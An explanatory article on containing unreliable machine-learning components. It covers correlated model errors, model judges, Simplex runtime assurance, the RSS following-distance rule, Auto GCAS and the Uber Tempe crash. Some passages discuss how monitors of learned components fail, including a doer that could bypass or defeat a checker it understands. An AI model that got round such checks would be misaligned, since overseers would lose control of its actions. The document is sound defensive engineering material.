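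This measure modestly predicted which pairs of models would choose the same wrong answers on ten unrelated benchmarks. Groups of five that scored high on it gave 11.4 wrong majority answers per 100 questions, compared with 12.7 for equally capable groups. Correct majority answers rose slightly, from 71.6 to 72.4, and in the remaining cases no answer had a majority. Removing one wrong answer in ten is worthwhile if the models are already running, but their errors are still far from independent. Tieman and Markou attribute the small effect partly to how similar the models were, even though they came from 20 providers.

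### Models as judges

Many developers use a second model to judge the first model's answers instead of voting with it, but shared errors weaken this arrangement too. Kim and colleagues simulated it by treating one model's answers as correct and grading the other models against them. Each judge overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, because it marked their wrong answers as correct whenever it made the same mistake. The overestimate was particularly large for models from the judge's own company. Judges also underestimated the accuracy of models better than themselves.

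Suppose a judge is also wrong on half of the questions that a model gets wrong, and gives the same wrong answer as the model in 60% of those cases. It will then miss 30% of the model's errors. A developer who knows only that the judge is right on 90% of all questions might expect it to miss 10%. Kim and colleagues recommend checking each combination of model and judge against known correct answers.

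A judge only has to check an answer, which is sometimes easier than producing one. For example, a judge that runs a program's tests has evidence that the model may have lacked when it wrote the program. The simulation does not cover judges of this kind.

### Asking one model several times

Language models choose their words partly at random, so a developer can also ask one model the same question several times and take the most common answer, a method called self-consistency. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues, 2025) reports that this raised an earlier model's score on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, by 17.9 percentage points.

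How much voting helps depends on the kind of error. In a long calculation, a model may slip at a different step each time, so the wrong answers differ while the right ones agree. If the model lacks a fact or misunderstands the question, it tends to make the same mistake in every sample. Arbuzov and colleagues therefore expect self-consistency to help with reasoning but not with recalling facts. They also cite evidence that it helps less as a model becomes more accurate.

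Eckhardt and Lee's reasoning applies here too, with θ(x) as the chance that one sample is wrong. With more samples, the vote is more likely to return the model's most common answer, whether or not that answer is right. In the car-wash tests, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right in 6 of 20 trials with one of the longer prompts. If its chance of being right was 30%, a majority of three samples would be right about 22% of the time, and a majority of 11 only about 8% of the time.

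Changing the input slightly between attempts can make the samples more varied. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) describes an experiment in which programs from the 1986 study were given a slightly different input after they failed. The chance that a program failed again ranged from 0 to 99%, depending on the fault. Rewording a question to a language model works similarly, and its effects probably vary just as much. Rewording would not have corrected the six models that preferred walking in all six wordings of the car-wash question.

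### Using disagreement as an alarm

Using two components to detect errors is often more useful than using three to outvote them. The average pair of student programs was wrong together on 13 inputs in a million, while the average vote of three was wrong on 37. A system that stops whenever its two programs disagree would therefore be safer than one that takes a vote of three, as long as stopping is safe. It would also have false alarms and interruptions, because the pair would disagree on about 1,380 inputs in a million.

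Trains can usually stop safely when two programs disagree. Knight and Leveson describe a signalling system around Gothenburg, Sweden, that ran two different programs and turned the signals red if their results differed. The Airbus A310 used two programs to control the flaps and slats on its wings, and disconnected the system if they disagreed for too long. This was acceptable because the crew had backup procedures for flying and landing without it.

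Disagreement can also reveal faults before a system enters service. In one experiment that Bishop describes, running three versions of a program side by side and investigating every difference exposed 31 of 33 known faults. Developers can likewise run several models on the same cases and have a person label those on which the models disagree. The cases on which all the models agree still need some checking, because the models may all make the same error.

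Whether to vote, stop or build one better component depends partly on how good the components already are. Bishop calculates that if each version of a program has a 50% chance of being fault-free, a group of three also has a 50% chance of having a fault-free majority. If each version's chance is 99%, using three cuts the risk by a factor of more than 30. This calculation assumes that the chances are independent and ignores the benefit of outvoting faults that differ.

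Aircraft makers have disagreed about whether to have separate teams write different versions of the same software. Littlewood and colleagues report that Airbus did this for the A320, A330 and A340, but that Boeing decided against it for the 777. Boeing thought keeping the teams apart would restrict communication between software and system engineers, which is an important way of catching mistakes in the requirements. As of 2001, nobody had reported a catastrophic failure caused by a software design fault in a system with this kind of protection. That is weak evidence in its favour, because the individual versions were also very reliable.

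Voting among learned components is most likely to help when errors vary between attempts or models and most voters are right even on hard inputs. Developers can check this by counting how often the components fail together on realistic cases, including rare ones. Without this count, agreement can easily create false confidence. For example, several models might all recommend walking to the car wash, even though the car has to be there to be washed.

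A second component is more likely to catch the first one's errors if it does a different job or uses different information, such as readings from another type of sensor. Bishop suggests using functional differences like these where they are available, because two programs that do the same job share any mistake about what the job should be. A nuclear plant, for example, can have both shutdown rods and borated water, and the water can stop the reaction even if the designers of the rods misunderstood what was needed.

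## How can a simple checker contain a complex model?

A checker can be far simpler than the model it guards. A driving model has to find a good path through traffic, while its checker only has to determine whether the next move would leave the car unable to avoid a crash. Engineers can often write that test as a few lines of arithmetic and even prove it correct.

Runtime assurance keeps an unverified component safe by pairing it with a verified checker and a verified fallback. A part is verified once engineers have shown, by some mix of proof, review and testing, that it meets its written specification. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, point out that verifying the checker gets no harder as the main component grows more complex, and that engineers don't have to repeat the work when that component changes, as it does when developers retrain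 a model.

### The Simplex architecture

The best-known form of runtime assurance is the Simplex architecture. The computer scientist Lui Sha and his colleagues developed it in the 1990s so that engineers could try out new control software on dangerous equipment. It has three parts:

- The main controller does the job well, but nobody has verified it. It can be a neural network.
- The backup controller is simple and verified, and only has to keep the system safe.
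- The decision module is the checker. It determines which of the two controls the machine.

Many times a second, the main controller proposes an action. The decision module predicts the state the action would lead to and tests whether the backup could still keep the system safe from there. If so, the action goes ahead; otherwise, the module discards it and the backup takes over.

The backup doesn't need to be able to do the main controller's job. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) calls this asymmetry fundamental to Simplex. For example, a delivery robot's main controller might navigate a whole building while its backup can only brake. In N-version programming, by contrast, every version has to do the whole job.

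### When to switch

It can be too late to keep a system safe even though it hasn't broken any safety rule yet. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour. It hasn't hit anything, but no backup can stop it in time. The decision module therefore has to check against the recoverable set, which contains every state from which the backup can keep the system safe indefinitely.

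Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, define this set precisely. Let f(s, a) be the state that follows when the system takes action a in state s, and let β(s) be the action that the backup would take. The recoverable set R is the largest set of states such that

if s is in R, then f(s, β(s)) is also in R, and R contains no unsafe state.

If the backup takes control while the system is in the set R, the system stays in R and so never becomes unsafe. R depends on the backup, since a backup that can steer as well as brake can rescue a car from more situations than one that can only brake.

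For example, the backup controller in Phan and colleagues' simulated rover brakes at 1.6 m/s², so the rover needs v²/(2 × 1.6) metres to stop from speed v. That is 20 cm at its top speed of 0.8 m/s and 5 cm at half that speed. The rover must also stop at least 20 cm short of any obstacle, plus 1 cm to allow for gaps between its sensors. Its state is therefore recoverable if the nearest obstacle is at least 41 cm away at top speed, or 26 cm at half speed.

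Suppose the rover is heading at top speed straight for an obstacle 42 cm away. The state is still recoverable, but the rover will travel 8 cm before the next check, a tenth of a second later. Braking from 34 cm would stop it only 14 cm from the obstacle, which is too close, so the decision module has to switch now.

Switching whenever an obstacle came within a metre would be just as safe, but the rover would often brake for obstacles that its main controller could easily steer around. Good switching rules can avoid most of this unnecessary switching. *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture for Systems with Approximate and Hybrid Dynamics* (2022) tested automatically derived rules on a simulated microgrid, a small local electricity network. Under these rules, the neural controller stayed in charge until shortly before a safety violation became unavoidable.

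The right moment to intervene can come early if the backup is weak. In another of Phan and colleagues' simulations, a neural network controlled an artificial pancreas, which delivers insulin to people with type 1 diabetes. The backup could only turn off the pump, because insulin can't be removed once it has been delivered. The decision module therefore had to reject an excessive dose before the pump delivered it, even if the patient's blood sugar was still normal.

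Time between checks also matters. In *A Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous UAS*, Slagel, White and colleagues used proof-checking software at NASA to verify the Simplex pattern while treating the main controller as a black box. In one of their examples, a drone must follow another without getting too close. Working through the proof revealed that the time between checks needs an upper limit, a requirement that a designer might easily have missed.

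### Blocking or adjusting an action

The doer/checker pattern is often less drastic than plain switching, in which the backup takes over completely. The doer, which may be a learned component, proposes a plan, and the checker either allows or blocks it. If the checker blocks it, the doer can propose another, and the fallback is needed only if no acceptable plan arrives in time.

The pattern works only if the doer cannot bypass the checker. If the doer can override a cautious checker, for example when it is confident that an apparent obstacle is only steam, a gross error in the doer can switch off the protection against gross errors. The checker also can't rely on the doer to report its own failures, because a model can pass every self-test while mistaking a truck for open sky. A good way to review a design is to ask whether a doer that was trying to cause an accident, and knew exactly how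 the checker works, could succeed. If it could, the checker doesn't fully contain it.

A checker without overrides will sometimes block safe actions. To simplify its calculations, it may leave a wide margin around every obstacle, which could keep a car out of an alley it would just fit through. A more precise checker would allow the car in, but it would be more complex and harder to verify.

Control barrier functions offer a third approach, in which a filter changes the proposed action as little as possible. The designer chooses a function h of the system's state that is positive when the system has safety margin to spare and zero at the edge of the safe set. The filter then picks the action closest to the proposed one that satisfies

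dh/dt ≥ −γh

where γ is a positive constant. The margin can shrink, but it has to shrink more slowly as it gets smaller, so it never falls below zero.

For a car approaching a wall, h can be the distance to the wall minus the braking distance. A car moving at 20 m/s that can brake at 4 m/s² has a braking distance of 50 m. With γ set to 1 per second, the condition limits this car's acceleration to at most 4 × (h/20 − 1) m/s². The table compares this filter with a plain switch, ignoring the delay between checks.

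| Distance to wall at 20 m/s | Margin h | Plain switching | Barrier function |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 m | 50 m | No change | Acceleration up to 6 m/s² allowed |
| 75 m | 25 m | No change | Acceleration up to 1 m/s² allowed |
| 70 m | 20 m | No change | No acceleration allowed |
| 60 m | 10 m | No change | Must brake at 2 m/s² or more |
| 50 m | 0 m | Backup brakes at 4 m/s² | Must brake at 4 m/s² |

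The filter intervenes earlier but more gently, which suits passengers better than sudden full braking. Its weakness is that it usually has to solve an optimisation problem at every step. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) warn in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* that this problem may have no solution, or that the software may fail to find a good one. For example, a car braking for a wall may have another car so close behind it that no action keeps a safe distance from both.

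### A following distance, worked in full

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is a set of rules for driverless cars from Mobileye, Intel's driving-technology company. One rule gives the minimum distance that a car must keep from the car in front:

d = v_r ρ + ½ a ρ² + (v_r + aρ)² / (2 b_r) − v_f² / (2 b_f)

Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, ρ is the rear car's response time, a is its maximum possible acceleration during that time, b_r is the braking the rear car can be relied on to apply, and b_f is the front car's hardest possible braking.

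The formula assumes that the front car brakes as hard as it can, while the rear car accelerates as hard as it can for the whole response time and then brakes only moderately. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022) explains that the rule lets the rear car do anything during the response time, so the calculation has to assume the worst.

Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s (about 45 mph) when the front car brakes at 8 m/s². The rear car takes 0.5 s to respond, during which it might accelerate at 2 m/s², and then brakes at 4 m/s².

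1. During the response time, the rear car travels 20 × 0.5 + ½ × 2 × 0.5² = 10.25 m and reaches 21 m/s.
2. It then needs 21² / (2 × 4) = 55.1 m to stop.
3. The front car stops in 20² / (2 × 8) = 25 m.
4. The minimum distance is 10.25 + 55.1 − 25 = 40.4 m, or about two seconds of driving.

In Simplex terms, a gap of at least 40.4 m is recoverable, and the backup is what RSS calls the proper response, braking at 4 m/s² or more, starting within half a second. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) formally proves that a car which starts at a safe distance and follows this rule will not hit the car in front, as long as that car brakes no harder than assumed. The proof holds however the main driving software sets the car's speed.

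The result depends heavily on the assumed braking. If the rear car could reliably brake at 8 m/s², the minimum distance would be only 12.8 m. Assuming 4 m/s² keeps hard braking in reserve but requires a longer gap, which other drivers may move into.

Even this short formula has a subtle flaw. It compares only the places where the cars stop, and *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (2019) points out that a rear car with better brakes could hit the front car before either has stopped. If we swap the two braking figures in the example, the formula gives a negative distance, which implies that no gap is needed, but the rear car would need about 1.9 m to avoid a collision. Engineers could find and fix this mistake because the whole rule fits on one line.

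*Critical concrete scenario generation using scenario-based falsification* (2022) describes the goal of RSS as ensuring that a car doesn't cause an accident, so the car can still be in one that someone else causes. If another driver cuts in recklessly and leaves a 10 m gap, the car must start the proper response, but under RSS it isn't responsible if they collide.

### Tests with deliberately bad networks

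*Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) describes how Collins Aerospace, an avionics maker, tested runtime assurance on a Boeing platform for autonomous taxiing. A neural network estimated the aircraft's position relative to the centreline from camera images, and the aircraft steered by this estimate. Three conventional monitors made their own estimates, one from GPS, one by detecting the painted line with ordinary image processing, and one by adding up measurements of acceleration. A selector picked the estimate with the highest confidence, and a separate module used it to predict where the aircraft would end up if it had to stop. This module could order the aircraft to slow down or halt. Slowing shortened the stopping distance and gave the network time to recover, so the aircraft did not have to stop on the runway for every brief error.

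The engineers then trained networks badly on purpose. They gave one network only morning images and ran it at 4 pm, with and without the monitors, and gave another only afternoon images and ran it at noon. In the noon run, the system predicted when the aircraft would drift too far from the centreline and slowed or halted it, which kept it on the runway. The monitors also intervened successfully in the 4 pm run.

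Cofer presents individual runs without failure rates, so the experiment shows that monitors can contain a bad network but not how reliably. Even to check a simple requirement, keeping to a painted line, the system needed three ways of measuring position and a way to choose between them. Cofer asks whether engineers can always make the monitors and backup simpler to verify than the network. Cofer (2023) reports in *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* that Collins later applied the approach to avoiding other aircraft, again with an intentionally defective network.

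In *The use of the Simplex architecture to enhance safety*, Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2026) built two physical systems that ran the neural network on a separate virtual machine from the checker and backup. A crash or delay in the network's software therefore could not stop the safety functions.

The first system balanced a pendulum upright. The checker combined the pendulum's angles and speeds into an instability index, which was 0 at perfect balance and 1 at the limit beyond which the backup was no longer sure to recover. When someone pushed the pendulum and the network began to lose control, the index passed 1 and the checker switched to the backup, which restored the balance. The checker also switched if the network's command was late, which was a real possibility because the controller had to act every 4 milliseconds and the slowest of 10,000 responses took 3.98.

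The second system was a rover driving along a corridor. Its checker used only distances from a lidar (a laser scanner) and divided the space near obstacles into three zones. It capped the rover's speed at 1.5 m/s in the outer zone and 1 m/s in the middle zone, and stopped the rover in the inner zone. When the researchers threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the checker triggered a stop within 100 milliseconds. When they doubled the network's speed commands, the caps slowed the rover near the walls, and it finished the course without a collision.

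These tests are good evidence that the approach works on real hardware, but there are too few of them to estimate how often it would fail. Nesti and colleagues also made compromises in their designs. They made the rover's side zones smaller than its front zone because larger ones would have caused many false stops in a corridor two metres wide. For the pendulum, they checked the current state instead of predicting the next one because computing time was limited. They acknowledge that guaranteeing stability requires the prediction. They relied instead on the wide margin in their estimate of the recoverable set, and omitting the prediction never caused a failure in their experiments.

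### Handing control back

In the original Simplex design, the main controller, once switched off, stayed off until a person turned it back on. Nesti and colleagues' rover works this way after a safety stop. That is reasonable for a rover in a corridor, but an aircraft or insulin pump may need its main controller back soon.

Handing control back as soon as the state is recoverable can make the two controllers alternate rapidly, because the main controller may immediately repeat its mistake. Designers therefore set a stricter condition for returning to the main controller than for staying with it. Nesti and colleagues' pendulum switches to the backup when the index passes 1 but returns to the network only when it falls below 0.1. Phan and colleagues' rover, which may have to brake 41 cm from an obstacle when moving at top speed, returns to its main controller only when every obstacle is at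 least 81 cm away. Another option is to simulate the main controller for several steps and return control only if it would not trigger another switch. Either rule is safe if the decision module keeps checking every action.

Phan and colleagues also used the time under backup control to retrain the network. While the backup drove, the network kept proposing actions without carrying them out, and the training software penalised the unrecoverable ones. The rover switched to its backup in 456 of 10,000 simulated runs. The researchers then tested the original and retrained networks without the backup from 1,000 starting points. The original network proposed an unrecoverable action in 100 tests and reached its target in 865. The retrained network proposed one in 8 tests and reached its target in 970. The obstacles were in the same places throughout, so this is evidence that retraining can correct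 mistakes in a familiar setting, but not that it prevents new ones elsewhere.

A checker can also prevent a model from learning from its mistakes during training. In an experiment with a simulated pendulum, Phan and colleagues trained some controllers by replacing each unrecoverable action with the backup's action and letting the controller learn from the replacement. All of these controllers proposed unrecoverable actions in every one of 1,000 tests. Controllers that had instead received penalties for their own bad actions proposed none. A developer who trains a model with its guardrail switched on should therefore make sure the model learns from the errors the guardrail catches.

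### Doing without a verified backup

Braking is easy to verify, but some systems need a backup that is too complex for this. A group of fast aircraft can't just stop, for instance. Mehmood and colleagues' Black-Box Simplex lets both controllers be unverified and instead checks the backup's plan each time, as follows:

1. The main controller proposes its next command.
2. The backup adds further commands to make a complete plan, ending in a condition that is safe indefinitely, such as parking or flying apart.
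3. The decision module simulates the whole plan. If the plan is safe throughout, the module stores it and carries out the first command.
4. If the plan is unsafe, or the simulation takes too long, the module discards it and carries out the next command from the last safe plan.

The proof is that if the system starts with a safe plan and only ever replaces it with another safe plan, it always has one to follow. This holds however many mistakes the controllers make, but a backup controller that rarely finds a safe plan will often prevent the main controller from acting.

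Mehmood and colleagues tested this on simulated F-16 fighter jets flying towards each other from points around a circle. The backup was a set of neural networks designed to keep two aircraft apart, which the researchers adapted for larger groups. The aircraft had to stay at least 1,500 feet apart. With three aircraft, two of them passed within 175 feet of each other under the networks alone, while Black-Box Simplex kept them at least 1,602 feet apart. With 15 aircraft, the networks alone caused a collision, while Black-Box Simplex kept them at least 1,500.5 feet apart. Black-Box Simplex also interfered less when the networks were safe. With four aircraft, the detours under the networks alone kept them at least 5,342 feet apart, compared with 1,600 feet under Black-Box Simplex.

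With this method, the simulation has to be verified instead of the backup. The decision module has to predict every aircraft's movements quickly and accurately, and the separation of 1,500.5 feet leaves almost no room for error. If the model is uncertain, the module has to calculate every state the system might reach and check that each one is safe. For seven simulated robots, this took about 2 milliseconds on a laptop.

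### A checker for fighter pilots

The best service record for this kind of guardrail belongs to the US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which takes over a fighter jet that is about to fly into the ground. The jet's main controller is the pilot, whom *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) treats as the complex component that nobody can verify. The paper also notes that Auto GCAS contains no machine learning.

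Auto GCAS uses GPS and a digital map of the terrain to predict whether the aircraft will hit the ground, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Congressional report commends AFRL for life saving collision avoidance technology*. If a crash is imminent, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up. It waits until the last instant because fighter pilots often fly low on purpose, and intervening too early would get in their way.

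Hobbs and colleagues describe one of Auto GCAS's rescues. In May 2016, a student pilot over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. His F-16 fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds, while his instructor shouted at him over the radio to recover. Auto GCAS took over and levelled the jet less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits the system with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s since its introduction in 2014. DefenceTalk reports that between 1992 and 2004 the Air Force had 34 accidents in which an F-16 under control flew into the ground, killing 24 people. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* states that the system can prevent 98% of such accidents.

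The 98% is an estimate by one of the system's developers, and a count of rescues leaves out false alarms and crashes that the system failed to prevent. Still, an unconscious pilot in a steep dive at 8,000 feet would almost certainly have died, so even a few such rescues are strong evidence that the checker works in service. They are also relevant to learned components because Auto GCAS would respond in the same way if a neural network's error had caused the dive. But a network might need rescuing much more often than a trained pilot, and the remaining 2% would then matter more.

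### What the guarantee assumes

Auto GCAS has an unusually favourable task. The ground stays still, maps of it exist, engineers understand how an F-16 flies, and pulling up nearly always helps. Proofs of safety for other systems depend on similar conditions, which are often harder to meet.

The checker needs correct information about the state of the system. *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* (2023) specifies trusted inputs for the monitors in its runtime assurance pattern. If the RSS rule requires a 40 m gap and perception software reports a 30 m gap as 45 m, the rule will approve a gap that is 10 m too short, even if engineers have carefully verified the formula.

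The model of the system's movement must also be right. Suppose the rear car in the RSS example keeps exactly the required distance of 40.4 m, but can brake at only 3 m/s² instead of 4 because the road is wet. If the front car makes an emergency stop, the rear car will hit it at 10.5 m/s, or about 23 mph. Designers can assume weaker braking, but assuming 3 m/s² increases the minimum distance to about 59 m. Nesti and colleagues had to set their rover's speed zones by experiment because its wheels slipped on the corridor floor.

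The backup has to work whenever the decision module switches to it, even though it may sit unused for months. If it shares a computer or power supply with the main controller, one fault can disable both. In aviation, the checker and backup may have to meet the highest assurance level, which applies to software whose failure could be catastrophic. The backup also needs a safe state to bring the system to, and stopping is not always safe.

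Finally, someone must be able to write the hazard as a rule that the checker can evaluate. Distance, height, speed and blood sugar suit such rules, but many gross errors don't involve a quantity like these. A car that drives between cones into an empty closed lane keeps a safe following distance, so the RSS rule would not stop it. A rule against entering closed lanes would be easy to write, but the checker would need an up-to-date map of closures or a reliable way to recognise cones. In the earlier arithmetic, if a hazard has no usable rule, the guardrail misses every error that leads to it. Hobbs and colleagues therefore recommend runtime assurance as a way to increase confidence in a system, not as a substitute for some confidence in its main controller.

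## What if the checker cannot see the world correctly either?

A driving checker usually gets the distances and speeds it tests from perception software, which turns raw sensor readings into a list of nearby objects with their positions, speeds and types. If the driving model uses the same list, a mistake in it gives both the same wrong information, which is a common-cause failure.

Engineers can't easily give the checker its own perception software. They can calculate stopping distance with a formula, but nobody can write a formula for which patterns of pixels show a pedestrian, so developers use machine learning for that job. *Model-Centered Assurance For Autonomous Systems* (Jha, Rushby and Shankar, 2020) describes the resulting dilemma. If the checker uses conventional software to perceive the road, its picture will probably be cruder than the model's and cause false alarms. (If it were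 just as good, the model could use it too.) If the checker uses machine learning instead, engineers have a second component that they can't verify.

Jackson, Richmond and colleagues (2021) reach a similar conclusion in *Certified Control*. They want a checker that is simple enough to verify, intervenes only when necessary and prevents accidents in a wide range of conditions, and they argue that a checker with its own perception can't meet all three requirements. Their example is a lidar in falling snow. A checker that treats every snowflake as an obstacle will keep stopping the car. One that ignores scattered reflections may also ignore a motorcycle, and an algorithm that can tell snow from a motorcycle is hard to verify.

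### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car run by Uber's self-driving division killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), gives a timeline of what the software did.

The car, a modified Volvo XC90, was travelling at about 44 mph on a dry road with street lighting. Its radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 350 feet (107 m) away. The software tracked her from then on but never classified her as a pedestrian.

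| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other (unknown object) | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between standing still and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
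| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The software predicted each object's path from its type and past positions. It assumed that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would continue along it, and that an unknown object would stay still. Whenever the software changed an object's type, it discarded the object's past positions. It therefore kept treating a woman walking steadily across the road as a new object, either standing still or moving along the next lane. Even classifying her correctly might not have helped immediately, because the software had to track someone continuously as a pedestrian before it could predict that they would cross outside a crosswalk.

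The NTSB estimated that full braking within 3.5 seconds of the first detection would have stopped the car in time. The software recognised an emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact, and the car then held off emergency braking for one second. Uber had programmed this delay because it was worried about violent braking for false alarms. The delay was meant to give the software time to check the hazard or the human operator time to take over, but the operator was looking away from the road.

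When the second ended, the car could no longer avoid the crash within its braking limits. Uber had not programmed it to brake hard just to make a crash less severe, so it sounded an alert and began planning a gradual slowdown. It hit the woman at 39 mph. The software could brake at up to 7 m/s², but could increase its braking by only 5 m/s² each second, so it needed 1.4 seconds to reach full braking. Even without the delay, the car would have hit her before it reached full braking.

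The Volvo had its own emergency braking system, which could detect pedestrians, but this switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the Volvo's brakes had no way to choose between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements. Its system avoided her in 17 of them and slowed the car to below 10 mph in the other three. These simulations assumed perfect sensors, but Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, recreated the crash with a real Volvo and a moving dummy. The car either missed the dummy or slowed a lot before hitting it.

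A checker that used Uber's list of objects would not have helped much, because the list showed nothing in the car's path until 1.5 seconds before impact. More of the same testing might not have exposed the problem either, as Uber's cars had already driven this route about 50,000 times.

After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's past positions when its classification changed and to allow for pedestrians crossing anywhere. It also removed the one-second delay, changed its radars' frequency and left Volvo's braking system switched on. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new software started braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided the woman. Uber reported that removing the delay had not caused more false alarms, but by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph, and false alarms could be more common at higher speeds.

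### Different kinds of sensor

The usual defence against a faulty sensor is to add others. Jha and colleagues doubt that several programs interpreting the same camera images will fail independently, but they think it plausible that different kinds of sensor will. For example, low sun can dazzle a camera without affecting radar.

Extra sensors add little protection if one piece of software can misinterpret or overrule all of them. Uber's car had a lidar, eight radars and eleven cameras, but its software merged their readings into a single list, and after the first half-second every classification in the NTSB's timeline came from the lidar.

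Volvo's braking system would have been more useful redundancy because it had its own radar and camera and could brake independently of Uber's software. Jha and colleagues recommend independent monitors like this for last-second protection. They also warn that such a monitor can do harm because it has no access to the main system's plan. For instance, if the main system moves over to give a cyclist more room, a separate lane-keeping system might steer the car back towards the cyclist.

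### Detecting obstacles without recognising them

A checker can keep a car from hitting an object without identifying the object. *Perception Simplex* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) applies the Simplex idea to perception on this basis. Its checker is a conventional program that looks for obstacles in lidar data and compares them with the objects that the driving software has detected. If the driving software has missed an obstacle that the car might hit, the checker brakes.

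The program uses geometry to detect obstacles. A lidar sends out a vertical stack of laser beams, and each beam normally hits the road a little further away than the one below it, so a line between neighbouring points is nearly flat. When the beams hit the back of a truck, the points lie one above another and the line is steep. The program marks an obstacle wherever the slope changes by more than 10 degrees. It would detect a truck that a neural network had mistaken for open sky. It also doesn't label objects, so it could not have changed their labels in Tempe.

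Because the program is so simple, the researchers could prove how tall an obstacle must be for the program to be sure of detecting it at a given distance. This gives a safe speed. If the program is sure to detect an obstacle from D metres away (less a safety margin), the car takes L seconds to react and it brakes at a m/s², then the highest safe speed v satisfies

D = vL + v²/(2a)

In the researchers' simulation, D was about 21 m for the back of an ordinary car. With L at 0.01 s and a at 7.5 m/s², the safe speed was 17.7 m/s, or about 40 mph.

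They tested the detector on 16 clear-weather scenes recorded by Waymo's cars. The scenes contained 7,565 instances of an obstacle that posed a collision risk, and an automatic comparison flagged 163 of these as possible misses. The researchers inspected the 163 by hand and attributed 153 to inaccurate labels. In the other ten, the detector had found the vehicle but split it into pieces. They therefore counted no real misses. By the rule of three, this would put the miss rate below about 1 in 2,500 if the instances were independent, but many show the same vehicle in successive frames. The test also didn't count false alarms.

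The researchers compared three set-ups in 2,400 simulated runs. In one, they deleted the obstacle from the driving software's output. In that set-up, the checker did as well as an ideal car that braked from the beginning, provided the starting speed was below the safe limit. Above the limit, the checker had more collisions than the ideal car.

The guarantee covers only obstacles that are standing still or moving away. It would not have covered the woman in Tempe, who was walking across the car's path, although the checker might still have braked for her. Weather also limits the checker. Bansal and colleagues estimate that haze cuts a lidar's range to a tenth and dense fog to a hundredth. For the simulated lidar, which has a 100 m range, haze would reduce the safe speed to about 27 mph. In dense fog the range would be 1 m, but the lowest beam reaches the road 3.9 m away, so the detector would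 not work at all.

### Letting the checker use the model's output

Perception Simplex also brakes too often. It doesn't know where the lanes are, so it may stop for a vehicle parked safely in the next one. Recognising lanes usually takes machine learning, and safety standards generally keep unverified outputs out of a checker. Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, ask when a checker can use such an output without losing its guarantee. Their answer depends on how information flows between the output and the function that the checker guards, which here is the model's obstacle detection:

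- If neither feeds into the other, the checker may use the output. Lane detection meets this condition in their system.
- If the output feeds into obstacle detection, the checker may not use it, because one error could then make both the model and the checker miss an obstacle.
- If obstacle detection feeds into the output, they leave the case out, because using it would create a loop that their proof doesn't cover.

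With lane information, the checker brakes for obstacles in the car's own lane, only releases the accelerator for those in the next lane, and ignores those further away. The researchers tested this in a simulator with an obstacle in the next lane that the model had missed. Perception Simplex finished the route in 1 of 10 runs and Synergistic Simplex in 7 of 10, and neither collided with anything. When the missed obstacle was in the car's own lane, both stopped in time in all 10 runs, while the model without a checker crashed every time.

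The checker can also pass information the other way, telling the planning software where the missed obstacle is so it can propose a safer route. In a separate simulation, the car completed 29 of 39 runs with this help instead of stopping. The researchers have not yet tested both links in one system.

The proof covers missed obstacles only when lane detection is correct. The researchers argue that a car needs correct lanes to drive safely anyway, just as it needs working brakes. But lane and obstacle detection can meet the researchers' definition of independence while using the same camera and lidar, so a single cause such as glare could make both fail.

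The checker in Synergistic Simplex also uses lane information, so a lane error can make it ignore a real obstacle. Suppose a lane error has a 20% chance of causing a dangerous action by itself, a missed obstacle has a 90% chance if nothing corrects it, and a lane error has a 50% chance of making the checker ignore that obstacle. If both errors happen together, the formulas in the paper give a 20% chance of a dangerous action with Perception Simplex, 56% with Synergistic Simplex and 92% with no checker. The added risk is marginal, as Bansal and colleagues claim, only if the two errors rarely coincide or lane errors rarely mislead the checker.

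### Asking the main system for evidence

Checking an answer is often much easier than finding it. Jackson and colleagues propose a design called certified control, which leaves the finding to the main system. Whenever the main system proposes an action, it must also give the checker a certificate containing sensor readings chosen to show that the action is safe. Each sensor digitally signs its readings, so the main system can leave readings out but can't invent them.

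In the snow example, the main system removes the lidar points that it believes are snowflakes and puts the rest in the certificate. Each remaining point shows that a laser beam travelled that far without hitting anything. The checker tests whether

1. every point is at least the car's stopping distance away,
2. the points extend across the full width and height of the lane, and
3. the gaps between neighbouring points are small enough.

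If all three are true, no object wider and taller than the permitted gaps can be within the stopping distance. When the main system mistakes a fallen branch for snow and removes the branch's points, it leaves a hole in the certificate. The checker rejects the certificate because of the hole, without having to recognise either snow or branches.

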